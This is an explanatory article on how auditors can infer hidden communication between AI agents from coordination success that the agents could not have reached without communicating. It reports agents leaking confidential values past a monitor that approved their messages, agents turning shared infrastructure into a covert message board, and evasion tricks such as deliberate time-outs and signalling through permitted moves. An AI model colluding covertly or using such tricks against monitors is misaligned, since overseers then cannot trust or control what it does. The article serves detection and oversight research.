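# Inferring hidden communication between AI agents from unexplained coordination success

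## Hidden channels between agents and the idea of detecting them by results

An AI agent is a program, today usually built on a large language model, that works on a task by calling software tools, writing files, sending messages and responding to the results. A multi-agent deployment runs several agents in a shared environment, where each agent's actions can change the conditions the others face. Sometimes one operator runs them all, as with a team of coding agents working on a single repository. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) describes other cases, in which agents from different organisations meet on marketplaces, review pipelines and shared tool servers, and nobody is in charge of the whole system.

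Operators often want agents to cooperate, but some arrangements only work if the agents stay separate. A second reviewer adds nothing if it has secretly agreed with the first to approve each other's work. A procurement auction needs bidders that compete, and Ghanem sketches how suppliers' agents could settle in advance who wins each round and at what price while each bid looks defensible on its own. Separation can also protect confidential information. *Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes two imagined agents that coordinate a military evacuation. One holds classified intelligence about enemy positions, and the other plans the routes but has no clearance to receive it. Both score when people get home safely, so leaking the intelligence would make their shared goal easier to reach. Many proposals for controlling advanced AI also depend on separation because they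 have one AI system check another, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that collusion between the two immediately undermines such a scheme.

A hidden channel is any route by which one agent's private information affects another agent's behaviour without the overseer's permission or knowledge. The route may be the wording of a permitted message, when an agent sends it, the order of the agent's queries, or a file that two agents can both open. In a 2026 incident at OpenAI, agents on separate tasks turned shared infrastructure into a message board. A channel does not require intent, but it must have an effect, so a note that no other agent ever acts on is not yet a channel. Permission to send a message does not cover everything the message conveys. If the overseer allows a summary of a public report and reads every word of it, the channel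 is still hidden if the choice of words gives away a client's secret.

### What an auditor can inspect

An auditor who suspects such a channel has three places to look: the messages, the insides of the models, and the results.

The obvious place to start looking for hidden communication is in the agents' messages and the tool calls and timestamps around them. Reading these catches clumsy attempts. Dineen and colleagues put a monitor between pairs of agents, and it rejected nearly all the final messages from one sender, Claude Sonnet 5.

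Looking inside the models means examining their weights, internal activations or private instructions. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a monitor that can only read the channels from one that can also examine each agent's state and rerun the agent to see what it would do. The added access is valuable, but an auditor often lacks it. Ghanem points out that when a deployment spans several organisations, none of them can look inside another's models. Even with full access, an auditor could miss a code, because a model's knowledge is implicit and spread over its parameters rather than stored as a searchable list of facts.

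An auditor can still examine results, meaning the bids, verdicts, guesses and prices that the agents produce and how well these turn out. The joint score measures how the agents perform together, such as the share of rounds in which they succeed as a team. An auditor can compute it without reading any messages, but the score means little without a baseline, and establishing one is most of the difficulty.

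*Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) already uses results in this way. It gives teams of agents a cooperative task and measures regret, here the shortfall from the best outcome the team could have reached. A language model also grades the agents' conversations for signs of collusion. The two measures sometimes disagreed, because some agents wrote plans to collude but then mostly chose actions that were not collusive. Nakamura and colleagues call this pattern "collusion on paper" and conclude that auditing only conversations or only actions misses part of what agents do.

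### Why a message can look innocent

The idea that reading messages may not reveal hidden communication is much older than language models. Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, restates a result he first presented at a 1983 conference as the prisoners' problem. Two prisoners want to plan an escape, and the warden lets them exchange messages only if he can read them all. They must therefore hide the plan in messages that he will read and approve.

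The story came from schemes for verifying a nuclear test ban. The country that hosts the monitoring equipment wants to be sure that the equipment transmits only the agreed data, while the receiver wants to be sure that nobody has forged the data. The proposed solution was to encrypt the messages and give the host the key for decrypting them. Simmons showed how to cheat this scheme. Suppose that each message has two valid encrypted forms, and that both decrypt to the same correct text. The host decrypts whichever one arrives and finds what it expected. The receiver, who knows both encryption keys, also notices which form the sender used, and that choice carries one extra bit that does not appear in the text. Under reasonable conditions, detecting the extra channel is as hard as breaking the cipher.

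Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, turned the warden's difficulty into statistics. (Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside an innocent-looking one.) Let P_C be the probability distribution of innocent messages and P_S the distribution of messages that carry something hidden. The warden sees a message and must decide which distribution produced it. How well this can go depends on the relative entropy between the two,

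D(P_C‖P_S) = Σ P_C(m) · log₂ [P_C(m) / P_S(m)],

where the sum runs over all possible messages m. The quantity is zero exactly when the distributions are the same, and then the warden does no better than by guessing without looking. If it is at most some small number ε, the warden's two errors constrain each other. A warden who never accuses an innocent prisoner must miss a hidden message with probability at least 2^(−ε). For ε = 0.1 that is 93%. Repetition helps the warden: over a hundred independent messages with the same ε, the floor drops to 2^(−10), about one in a thousand. If ε is zero, no number of messages helps.

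Cachin points out a weakness in the model. A message can be hidden perfectly in random bits if innocent messages are also random bits, but no warden would let prisoners exchange random bits. The theorem is therefore useful only where the model of innocent messages fits real ones. Nobody has an exact distribution of innocent business prose, so a language-model agent cannot be sure that its messages match it, and an auditor cannot be sure of noticing when they don't.

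The same model makes it possible to audit by results. Cachin requires that the receiver in any working scheme learn something about the hidden content. So even when the messages look perfectly normal, what the receiver knows afterwards depends on the secret. If the receiver acts on that knowledge, its actions depend on the secret too. An auditor who knows the secret can check for this dependence, but the warden in the story cannot, because he does not know it.

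### Secret collusion between language models

Motwani and colleagues applied these ideas to language-model agents and gave the subject its name. They say agents collude when they coordinate in ways that depart from the rules the system's designer intended, and collude secretly when they do so through hidden messages in ordinary-looking communication. They explain the incentive for secrecy by supposing that an agent's objective is the sum of two parts, success at the task and compliance with conditions on how to achieve it. Colluding raises the first part and getting caught lowers the second, so collusion that stays hidden scores higher than honest work. They take for granted that the penalty is larger than the gain, which must be true for honest work to score higher than open collusion. Training towards a badly specified objective could be enough to produce secret collusion, even without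 any wish to deceive.

Their experiments used models that are now old. GPT-4 got covert messages past an equally capable overseer about 26% of the time, and Hammond and colleagues report 18% for GPT-3.5 and 16% for Mixtral 8x7B. Motwani and colleagues thought that monitoring and standard security practice were probably adequate at that level of capability, but warned that it was rising fast.

The countermeasures they discuss mostly work on messages, model internals or capabilities. A monitor can look for statistical anomalies in the text, inspect the agents' states, or paraphrase messages in transit, and a developer can filter training data or restrict tools. They acknowledge that anomaly detection has little to find when the hiding is perfect, and that paraphrasing leaves an agent free to choose what to say even if it can't control the wording. They do not include comparing joint results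 with what separate agents could achieve. Hammond and colleagues come somewhat closer. They ask for general methods of detecting collusion, cite an information-theoretic measure by Bonjour and colleagues (2022) that applies to arbitrary models, and suggest using interpretability tools to understand systems' goals. This research agenda leaves open how an auditor should decide that a team has done too well.

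### The inference from results

The reasoning has four steps:

1. Find the no-communication limit, the highest expected joint score that the agents can reach if nothing passes between them during the task.
2. Measure the joint score and subtract the limit. The difference is the excess, and it has to be larger than luck would plausibly produce.
3. Exclude the other explanations: a faulty test, a leak from somewhere other than the agents, or a common cause, meaning something that shaped both agents beforehand and makes their actions agree.
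4. Conclude that information passed between the agents by some route.

In a simple game, a computer draws a number from 1 to 4, all equally likely, and shows it to one agent. Another agent has to guess it. The two may agree on any plan beforehand and even share a long list of random digits. But the guesser has no information that depends on the draw, so any answer it gives has a 25% chance of being right, whatever the plan.

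Now suppose the guesser is right in 60 rounds out of 100. Luck alone would give about 25, usually within four or five either way, so it is not a plausible explanation. Other possible explanations are that the random number generator repeats itself, the test software copied the number into the guesser's instructions, or someone dropped failed rounds from the log. Once the auditor has excluded these, the remaining explanation is that information about the number passed from the agent that saw it to the agent that guessed it. The auditor cannot tell from the score how the information passed or whether either agent was trying to communicate.

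The conclusion is strong because the auditor drew the number at random and showed it to only one agent, so shared training could not help the other guess it. If the task were instead for both agents to name *the same* number, they could succeed every time without communicating by both saying 1. The limit without communication would then be 100%, so a score of 60% would not be evidence of a hidden channel.

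Dineen and colleagues ran a realistic version of the guessing game. A security provider's agent knew which of four network connections was malicious and had instructions to keep the finding confidential. A customer's agent chose one connection to block. In ten games with the model GPT-5.6 Sol in both roles, the customer's agent ended up blocking the right one 98.8% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The monitor had approved every final message, so it missed a channel that was evident from the results. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the sender, however, the score stayed near chance, and with Claude Opus 5 a channel formed in three of ten games.

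It was also a favourable case for the auditor because the researchers had drawn the secret themselves, knew the odds, and scored an action that depended directly on the secret. Ordinary work rarely meets these conditions. For two agents that review software or set prices, even the limit in the first step may be hard to state.

### Coordinated, communicated, colluded

People who find a suspicious score tend to run three claims together, and the evidence for one is often not evidence for the next.

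Agents coordinate when their actions fit together in a way that serves a joint result. They can do this without communicating. Motwani and colleagues report a test in which GPT-4 had to pick the number that a copy of itself would pick. The two copies matched about 49% of the time without exchanging any messages. Hammond and colleagues note that when two decisions correlate, information must have reached both, but that its source may be a common cause rather than a message.

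Claiming that the agents communicated goes further, because it means that one agent's private information changed what another did. Most communication is entirely proper. It involves a hidden channel only when the overseer has not permitted it or does not know about it. The four-step inference, if it succeeds, supports only this claim.

Collusion also involves a victim or a broken rule, and definitions differ on this point. Hammond and colleagues define it as generally secretive cooperation at someone else's expense, which can be tacit, with no communication between the parties. Motwani and colleagues ask whether the agents departed from the designer's rules. Nakamura and colleagues ask whether a group of agents steered the system away from its intended objective, and they measure this as a loss on that objective.

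These differences can change whether an auditor finds collusion. Inferring a hidden channel starts with a team that scores too high, whereas the test in *Colosseum* looks for an objective that is too low. In the security game, the customer's agent blocks the right connection and the joint score rises. An auditor who used blocked attacks as the objective would find no loss and conclude that there was no collusion, even though the provider's agent had revealed what it was told to keep secret.

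## Calculating how well agents can do without communicating

The first step of the inference, finding the no-communication limit, can be done by hand for a small class of tasks that quantum physicists and computer scientists call nonlocal games. *Consequences and Limits of Nonlocal Strategies* (Cleve, Høyer and colleagues, 2010) defines a game in which a referee draws a pair of questions at random, sends one to each of two players, and applies a fixed rule to their answers to decide whether they have won. The players know the rule and the probability of each question. They can agree on any strategy beforehand but cannot communicate once the questions arrive. An auditor who tests two AI agents acts as the referee.

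### The model

Call the agents' private inputs x and y, and their actions a and b. Let λ (lambda) stand for everything the agents already share when the auditor draws the inputs. If nothing passes between them afterwards, the probability of a pair of actions is

P(a,b|x,y) = Σ_λ P(λ) · P(a|x,λ) · P(b|y,λ).

The first agent acts on x and λ, the second acts on y and λ, and the sum averages over the possible values of λ. Because the agents don't communicate, the first agent's factor doesn't depend on y, and the second's doesn't depend on x.

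For two language-model agents, λ includes their shared training, their prompts, a plan they wrote the day before and any list of random digits that both hold. *Learning to Coordinate via Quantum Entanglement in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gardiner, Romero and colleagues, 2026) points out that separate agents need quantum equipment to go beyond the behaviours that λ allows.

Agents who obey this formula can still match each other closely. *Online Matching Coins* (Finch, 2014) describes a game with a random number from 1 to 4. One agent learns whether the number is odd, the other learns whether it is at most 2, and both have to name it. Each agent alone can be right only half the time, but with a plan they can be right in the same rounds. The first agent names 1 for an odd number and 4 for an even one, while the second names 1 for a low number and 4 for a high one. Both are then right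 whenever the number is 1 or 4, which is half the time. No plan beats that in a single round, because the two can't both be right more often than either one is. An auditor who multiplied the two agents' individual rates would expect the pair to succeed in only 25% of rounds, and would mistake an innocent 50% for evidence of a channel.

### Why shared randomness cannot raise the limit

Suppose that the two agents share a list of a million random digits and use it to pick a joint strategy each round. For each value λ of the digits used in a round, they have an expected score S(λ), so their overall expected score is Σ_λ P(λ) · S(λ). This weighted average can't exceed the largest S(λ), so the agents would do at least as well by playing the strategy for that λ every round. By the same argument, random choices that each agent makes privately can't raise the best score they can achieve.

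That leaves only fixed strategies, in which one agent follows a rule a(x) and the other a rule b(y). The limit is

max Σ_{x,y} P(x,y) · V(a(x), b(y), x, y),

where V is the score for a given combination of actions and inputs, and the maximum runs over all pairs of rules. Cleve and colleagues give this formula for games that the players either win or lose. Deshpande and Kulkarni (2022), in *The Quantum Advantage in Decentralized Control*, prove the same result for a wider class of joint decisions, including those with graded costs.

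The limit covers every possible plan, so an auditor doesn't need to know how capable the agents are or how long they conspired beforehand.

The argument requires λ to be independent of the inputs, meaning that the weights P(λ) are the same for every x and y. Deshpande and Kulkarni call shared randomness of this kind passive and treat the condition as crucial. If an auditor's software generates its "random" secrets from the date, for example, both agents can compute the secret, and the uninformed one is right every time even though nothing passed between them. Gardiner and colleagues observe that any joint behaviour fits a formula of this shape if the shared part may vary with the inputs. Without independence, therefore, any score can be explained without communication.

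Discarding failed rounds can also break the condition. Suppose the auditor discards rounds in which a tool times out, and the agents have agreed in advance on a random guess for each round. The informed agent lets its tool time out whenever the secret differs from the agreed guess. With four possible secrets, three quarters of the rounds are discarded and the guesser is right in all the others. Counting every time-out as a loss brings the score back to 25%.

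### A planted secret

The number from 1 to 4 in the earlier guessing game was a planted secret, a value that the auditor draws at random and shows to only one agent. The model gives its 25% limit in one line. For a given λ the other agent names each value with some probability, and these probabilities add up to 1. Its chance of being right is

Σ_x ¼ · P(b = x|λ) = ¼.

This holds for every λ, so every strategy, including the best, has an expected score of 25%. With n equally likely values, the expected score is 1/n. If the values are not equally likely, the guesser does best by always naming the most common one, so when the most common of four values occurs 40% of the time, the highest expected score is 40%.

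Permitted messages can raise the limit. If the informed agent may send one of two status codes, the pair can agree that each code stands for a different one of the four values, and the guesser will be right half the time. In general, a permitted message with k possible versions allows a success rate of at most k/n, as long as k is no larger than n. This bound does not help with free text, because even a short sentence has far more than four possible versions. In the network-security game of Dineen and colleagues, the 25% benchmark was the score expected if the agents followed the instruction to keep the finding confidential and their permitted messages contained nothing about the malicious connection.

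### A game in which both agents hold something private

Unlike the planted-secret game, where only one agent has private information, the CHSH game (named after the physicists Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt) gives each agent a private random bit. One agent receives x and answers with a bit a, and the other receives y and answers with a bit b. All four combinations of x and y are equally likely. The agents win if a XOR b equals x AND y, which means they must give different answers when both inputs are 1 and the same answer otherwise.

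An agent with one input bit and one output bit has only four fixed strategies: always answer 0, always answer 1, copy its input, or reverse it. A pair of agents therefore has sixteen combinations of strategies. The table shows how many of the four input pairs each combination wins on.

| First agent | Second always 0 | Second always 1 | Second copies y | Second reverses y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
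| Always 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Copies x | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Reverses x | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

No combination wins on all four, so the limit is 75%. *Parallel lives* (2017) gives a shorter proof. Write a₀ and a₁ for the first agent's answers to 0 and 1, and b₀ and b₁ for the second agent's. Winning every time would require

- a₀ XOR b₀ = 0
- a₀ XOR b₁ = 0
- a₁ XOR b₀ = 0
- a₁ XOR b₁ = 1.

The XOR of the four left-hand sides is 0, because each answer appears twice and cancels. The XOR of the right-hand sides is 1, so the four equations can't all be true, although any three can. With three bits of shared randomness, the agents can spread their losses evenly, winning 75% of the time on every input pair. An auditor therefore can't count on finding an input pair on which agents that aren't communicating always fail.

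A score above 75% means that information about at least one input reached the other agent, but it doesn't show which agent sent it. One bit is enough to win every round, because an agent that knows both x and y can work out which answer wins given its partner's plan. Each agent could still answer 0 and 1 equally often, so an auditor who looked at either agent alone would see nothing unusual.

Two agents can win about 85% of rounds without exchanging a message if each holds one of a pair of entangled particles. Each agent uses its input bit to choose how to measure its particle, and the outcomes are correlated in a way that no prearranged plan can reproduce. Ordinary software computes its answers from its inputs, stored data and random numbers. The formula with λ already covers all of these, so agents running on ordinary software can't win more than 75% of rounds without communicating.

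### From an excess to an amount of information

A score above the limit also puts a minimum on how much information got through. The tool for this is an inequality that Robert Fano derived in the early 1950s. Take a planted secret with n equally likely values and a guesser that is wrong in a fraction e of rounds. Before the round, the uncertainty about the secret is log₂ n bits, which is 2 bits for four values. Someone who sees only the guess could recover the secret by asking two more questions. The first is whether the guess is right, and the answer is worth

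h(e) = −e · log₂ e − (1−e) · log₂(1−e)

bits on average. The second, needed only when the guess is wrong, is which of the other n−1 values is correct, and its answer is worth at most log₂(n−1) bits. The uncertainty that remains after seeing the guess is therefore at most h(e) + e · log₂(n−1). Subtracting this from the original uncertainty gives the least information I that the guess must contain about the secret:

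I ≥ log₂ n − h(e) − e · log₂(n−1).

A guess can't contain more information about the secret than the guesser received, so the same number is a lower bound on the information that reached the guesser. For a secret with four possible values and 50% accuracy, the bound is 2 − 1 − 0.79, or about 0.21 bits per round.

| Accuracy on four equally likely values | Least information received per round |
|---|---|
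| 25% | 0 bits |
| 40% | 0.08 bits |
| 50% | 0.21 bits |
| 60% | 0.40 bits |
| 75% | 0.79 bits |
| 95% | 1.63 bits |
| 100% | 2 bits |

By the same formula, GPT-5.6 Sol's 98.8% success rate in the network-security game means the customer's agent received at least 1.89 of the secret's 2 bits.

The amount of information a guesser receives can be much larger than the floor. A guesser that always learns whether the secret is in the upper or lower half receives 1 bit per round and is right 50% of the time. A guesser that learns the whole secret in a third of the rounds and guesses blindly in the others is also right 50% of the time, but receives only 0.67 bits per round on average. If a guesser learns the secret and ignores it, its accuracy stays at 25% and the floor is zero. A guesser that is never right has received at least 0.42 bits, because it must know which value to avoid. These figures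 all refer to long-run accuracy, which an auditor can only estimate from a finite number of rounds, so the auditor also needs a significance test.

For the CHSH game, *Quantum information advantage based on Bell inequalities* (2026) derives a comparable result for agents that receive the inputs for many rounds at once. The result relates how often the agents win to how much the first agent's message reveals about that agent's inputs.

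### Tasks that are not guessing games

Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner's 1972 book *Economic Theory of Teams* sets out a theory of what separate decision-makers can achieve in more ordinary work. Radner (2018), in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, defines a team as a group of decision-makers who have common interests and beliefs but control different decisions and may act on different information. Each member follows a rule for choosing an action based on what it knows. The team's optimum is the best expected result that any combination of these rules can achieve.

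*On Team Decision Problems with Nonclassical Information Structures* (2021) explains that in a static team, no member's decision affects what another member learns. The team's optimum is therefore the no-communication limit. The CHSH game is a small example. Deshpande and Kulkarni work out another, in which two agents each get an unreliable reading of a hidden bit and output a bit, and the team's estimate is the XOR of the two outputs. If both values of the hidden bit are equally likely and matter equally, the best plan is for the agent with the less reliable reading to always output 0 and for the other to report its reading. If the readings are right 70% and 80% of the time, the team can be right at most 80% of the time.

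The limit in this example is exact but useless for detecting a channel. Agents that pooled their readings would still be right only 80% of the time, because they could do no better than follow the more reliable reading when the two disagreed. An auditor needs a task on which communication would help, preferably by a lot. Cleve and colleagues describe a game in which two players pretend to have coloured a ring of n points, where n is odd, with two colours so that neighbours always differ. The limit without communication is 1 − 1/(2n), which is 83% for three points but 99.5% for 101 points, where secret communication could raise the success rate by only about half a percentage point.

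Even for static teams, the calculation quickly becomes too large. An agent with ten possible inputs and four possible actions has 4¹⁰ fixed strategies, about a million, so two such agents have about a trillion combinations. We can reduce the search to about a million cases by taking each of the first agent's strategies in turn and working out the second agent's best reply separately for each of its inputs. But if the input is a string of 20 bits, a single agent making a yes-or-no decision has 2 to the power of 1,048,576 strategies. A few cases have simple solutions. *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* cites Radner's result that when all the random quantities follow normal distributions and the cost is quadratic, some optimal rules are linear functions of what each member observes. It also cites a proof by Tsitsiklis and Athans that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known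 algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time as the problem grows.

The limit on how well agents can do without communicating is even harder to calculate when they work over many steps, because each agent's actions change the situation the others face. The standard model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or DEC-POMDP. It consists of the possible states of the world, the probability of moving from one state to another given everyone's actions, the probability of what each agent then observes, and a reward that all the agents share. An agent's policy assigns an action to every history of observations the agent might have. The limit is the highest expected total reward that any combination of policies can achieve over the task.

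This limit can include what agents achieve by signalling through their environment. If one agent can move a box and another can see it, the box's position can serve as a signal in the model, and the best combination of policies will use it if that improves performance. The auditor must therefore determine which of these routes the overseer permits and leave the others out of the model. If the model lets both agents write to and read a shared folder, the limit will include whatever they could achieve by leaving notes there.

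*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) proves that the problem is NEXP-complete for two or more agents and a limited number of steps. No algorithm can therefore solve every case in polynomial time, and the worst cases probably take doubly exponential time. The proof uses, in effect, a no-communication game. Each agent sees one position on a huge grid and names the type of tile that belongs there. The agents are penalised if their answers break simple rules, such as that tiles in neighbouring positions must fit together. They can avoid every penalty only if some tiling of the whole grid satisfies the rules. Calculating the limit for such games would therefore also determine whether that tiling exists, which is already known to be an NEXP-complete problem.

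*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) notes that the problem is undecidable when the number of steps is unlimited, so no algorithm can solve every case. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) gives polynomial-time algorithms for certain tasks that have a definite goal and in which each agent's actions affect only its own part of the world. An auditor of language-model agents usually can't run any such algorithm, because it would require transition probabilities, which nobody has for a software repository or a marketplace.

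### Upper bounds

An auditor doesn't need the exact limit if they have an upper bound on it, because any expected score above the bound is also above the limit. Searching for good strategies only gives a lower bound. If the best strategy an auditor can find scores 70% and the agents score 80%, the agents may have found a better strategy that doesn't require communication.

The easiest upper bound is the score of a single agent that sees all the inputs. This bound is often far too high; in the CHSH game, for example, it is 100%. *Non-signaling Approximations of Stochastic Team Problems* (Saldi, Karıksız and colleagues, 2019) uses a tighter one. It drops the formula with λ and requires only that no agent's choices reveal anything about another's input. Finding the best score under this weaker rule is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently.

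For the planted secret, the weaker rule gives exactly 25%, because the guesser's answer can't depend on a value that only the other agent saw. Entangled particles therefore would not help the guesser. For the CHSH game, the rule gives no useful limit. *Nonlocal Games Through Communication Complexity and Quantum Cryptography* (2025) gives the bound as 100%, which a hypothetical device called a PR box would reach.

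Saldi and colleagues tighten the bound by adding imaginary copies of an agent to the team. The CHSH game shows why this works. Suppose a device won every round and the second agent had a twin. The second agent receives y = 0 and answers b, while the twin receives y = 1 and answers b′. To win with the first agent's answer a, they need a XOR b = 0 and a XOR b′ = x, where x is the first agent's input. Then b XOR b′ = x, so the second agent and its twin could work out x by comparing answers, which the rule forbids. As the number of copies grows, the bound approaches the true limit, but each copy makes the linear program larger.

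### When agents can see each other's moves

Repeating a game can raise the limit on how well agents can do without communicating, if they see what happened in earlier rounds. *Online Matching Pennies* (Gossner, Hernandez and Neyman, 2003) studies how much a player who knows the future, the prophet, can tell a follower through its moves. *Optimal Use of Communication Resources* (Gossner, Hernandez and Neyman, 2006) extends the analysis to games in which communication is limited or lowers the players' payoffs.

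Finch works through a version in which a fair coin is tossed repeatedly. Before each toss, Alice and Bob both guess the result, and they win if both are right. Only Alice knows the sequence in advance. After each toss they see the result and each other's guesses, but they have no other contact. In a single round, their chance of winning is at most 50%, because Bob can only guess.

Over many rounds, Alice can use some of her guesses as signals. In the simplest scheme, the tosses come in pairs, and Bob makes the same guess for both tosses in a pair. Alice has already told him the result of the second toss, so they always win that one. On the first toss, she guesses the result of the next pair's second toss, even if that is wrong for the current toss. They still win the first toss a quarter of the time, when her signal and Bob's guess both happen to be correct. Their average success rate is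 62.5%.

A better scheme uses groups of three tosses. Bob guesses each group's most common value all three times. Usually one toss differs from the other two. Bob will guess that toss wrong, so Alice can use her own guess on it to signal the most common value of the next group. She risks losing a winnable round only when all three tosses are the same. This scheme wins 17 rounds out of 24, or about 70.8%.

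The best possible success rate is about 81.1%. It is the solution x of

h(x) + (1−x) · log₂ 3 = 1,

where h is the function from Fano's inequality. The left side is the most information per round that Bob can get from seeing the coin and Alice's guess if they win a fraction x of the time. The right side is the one bit of information in each toss. If they won more often, Alice would make too few wrong guesses to tell Bob what he needs to know.

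An auditor who used the one-round limit of 50% would rightly conclude that information had passed from Alice to Bob, but would be wrong to assume that they had an extra connection, because their permitted guesses were enough to convey it. If the overseer had accepted that guesses can serve as signals, the right limit would be 81.1%. If not, Alice's signalling is itself a hidden channel.

Cuff and Zhao (2011), in *Coordination using Implicit Communication*, show that the best average score is the same even if the coin is hidden from Bob and he sees only Alice's past guesses. They suggest a financial version of the problem, in which two trading systems collude through the timing of their purchases and sales, and ask how much the systems could communicate this way without reducing their profits.

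An auditor can prevent this either by hiding the agents' moves from each other or by drawing each secret only when its round begins. Alice's early guesses help Bob only because she knows later tosses. If nobody knows the next toss yet, nothing in the earlier rounds can contain information about it, so the limit in every round is 50% again.

### Designing a test with a known limit

A reliable test uses fresh random inputs. The auditor draws them from a known distribution after the agents' last permitted contact, shows each input only to the agent it is meant for, and scores an action that depends on the inputs. The auditor counts every round, including those with errors and time-outs. Under these conditions, the auditor can calculate the limit on how well the agents can do without communicating, and that limit holds for any model, however it was trained.

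Ordinary work rarely provides the information needed to calculate how well agents could do without communicating. Suppose two agents review the same software and agree on 90% of the files. They read the same code, so their inputs overlap, and nobody knows how likely each kind of bug was. If they are copies of one model, their shared training may also make them overlook the same bugs. An auditor could plant a secret by picking one of four test files at random, telling one reviewer to start with it, and recording which file the other opens first. If the reviewers don't communicate, their choices will match 25% of the time, even if the second reviewer has a favourite file. This test would catch a channel that carries the instruction, but it would not show how much the reviews could agree without communication.

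## Measuring a baseline when no limit can be calculated

For most real tasks, the no-communication limit cannot be calculated, so an auditor must measure a baseline instead. The auditor can run the same agents with every route between them closed, pair each agent with an unfamiliar one, compare the team's result with a best result known in advance, or score how much each agent's actions benefit another. Unlike a calculated limit, which covers every plan the agents could have made, a measured baseline covers only what particular agents did in particular runs. It can therefore be too low, which causes false alarms, or too high, which hides a channel.

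### Running the same agents in isolation

The isolated baseline is the joint score of the same agents with every route between them closed. Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, measured one under unusually clean conditions. They gave each of four agents a short arithmetic task and a key-value store, where an agent can save a value under a name and look it up later. The instructions described the store as part of the agent's own workspace and never mentioned other agents, but all four shared it. Two of the agents each had half of the same problem, and neither could see the other's number. In one run, the digits of one agent's number added up to 34, the digits of the other's added up to 39, and both agents had to report the product of the two sums, 1,326.

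With the shared store, both agents reported the right answer in 49 of 50 runs. In a second version of the software, which another researcher built independently, they did so in 47 of 50. The researchers then gave each agent a private store with the same commands. In 50 runs of each version, the agents were never both right.

This task is simple enough that the baseline can be checked against a calculated limit. If each agent assumed that its partner's digit sum equalled its own, both would be right whenever the two sums matched, which is about 4% of the time. No plan does better without communication. The isolated agents scored zero because they had no such plan, so their baseline was slightly below the limit.

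Suppose a team succeeds in 40% of runs when its agents are isolated and 55% in ordinary operation. It may have a hidden channel, or it may have used permitted contact before the task to work out a better plan, a chance the isolated agents never had. To make the comparison fair, the auditor should give the isolated agents the same memories and the same chance to plan, and close the communication routes only when the task begins.

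The comparison also assumes that isolation changes only the routes. Language-model agents are sensitive to small changes in their instructions. When Abrahamsson and colleagues removed the words "check your workspace again before submitting" from the instructions in this experiment, the number of runs in which GPT-6 Astra agents read each other's entries fell from 50 out of 50 to 1 out of 50, in both versions of the software. The shared store was still there, but the agents no longer looked at it after their partners had written to it. An auditor who rewrote the instructions for the isolated runs could cause a similar drop without closing any route.

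For the same reason, a private store is a better control than no store. Abrahamsson and colleagues also ran agents with no store, which meant deleting a paragraph of the instructions and three of the four commands. Scores fell to zero in that case too. If they had fallen only partway, it would have been unclear how much of the drop came from the lost information and how much from the changed instructions.

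Even the surrounding software can change the score. Given the same prompts, GPT-5.4 mini agents read each other's entries in 26 of 49 usable runs in the first version of the software but only 7 of 28 in the second. The score also depends on which runs count as usable. In one set of 50 runs, two GPT-5.4 mini agents were both right in 32, and the other 18 ended in invalid replies or errors, so the success rate was 100% among usable runs but 64% among all runs. An auditor should therefore measure both scores with the same software and count failed runs the same way.

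The hardest part is closing every route the agents could use to communicate. In the 2026 OpenAI incident, the open route was a package cache, a store of downloaded software that nobody had designed for messages. If an auditor disconnects the chat channel but leaves such a cache in place, the supposedly isolated agents can still communicate, and the excess over the baseline disappears. Leaving a monitored message channel open is also unsafe. The agents that Dineen and colleagues tested recovered a withheld value far above chance even though a monitor passed their messages.

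### Replacing messages with random ones

Cutting off messages removes text from an agent's prompt, and that alone may change what the agent does. A stricter control leaves a message in place but makes it meaningless. Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) used both controls in *When Numbers Start Talking*, where pairs of GPT-4o agents played four standard games in which each player either cooperates or defects.

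| Game | Both cooperate | Only one defects | Both defect | Usual incentive in a game of this name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmony | 5 each | Defector 3, cooperator 2 | 1 each | Always cooperate |
| Snowdrift | 3 each | Defector 5, cooperator 0 | 1 each | Do the opposite of the other player |
| Stag Hunt | 4 each | Defector 3, cooperator 0 | 2 each | Do the same as the other player |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 each | Defector 5, cooperator 0 | 1 each | Always defect |

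The table treats the numbers in the paper as rewards, because Stag Hunt has its usual incentives only under that reading. The paper gives the same numbers for Snowdrift and the Prisoner's Dilemma. Either this is a misprint or the agents played one game under two names, so the Snowdrift results warrant some caution.

Each pair played under one of eight communication conditions:

- no messages
- messages in English
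- ten decimal numbers, with an instruction to use them to communicate
- ten hexadecimal (base 16) numbers, with the same instruction
- ten decimal numbers that the agents produced with no stated purpose
- ten hexadecimal numbers that the agents produced with no stated purpose
- decimal numbers from an ordinary random number generator
- hexadecimal numbers from the same generator.

The agents that had to communicate in numbers received no code, so they had to give the numbers any meaning themselves. The researchers also told each agent to be either cooperative or selfish, which gave cooperative, mixed and selfish pairs. For every combination of game, condition and type of pair, they ran 50 single-round games and 20 ten-round games. The agents knew how many rounds they would play.

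Buscemi and colleagues first measured how random the numbers looked. If symbol i makes up a share p_i of everything sent, and there are m possible symbols, the normalised Shannon entropy is

−Σ p_i · log p_i / log m.

The entropy is 1 when all the symbols are equally common and 0 when the sender always uses the same one. Each cell below gives the entropy in single-round games, then in ten-round games.

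| Source of the numbers | Harmony | Snowdrift | Stag Hunt | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents told to communicate, decimal | 0.449 / 0.209 | 0.539 / 0.624 | 0.497 / 0.483 | 0.394 / 0.429 |
| Agents told to communicate, hexadecimal | 0.840 / 0.792 | 0.926 / 0.857 | 0.916 / 0.885 | 0.916 / 0.876 |
| Agents given no purpose, decimal | 0.955 / 0.948 | 0.959 / 0.946 | 0.960 / 0.951 | 0.960 / 0.951 |
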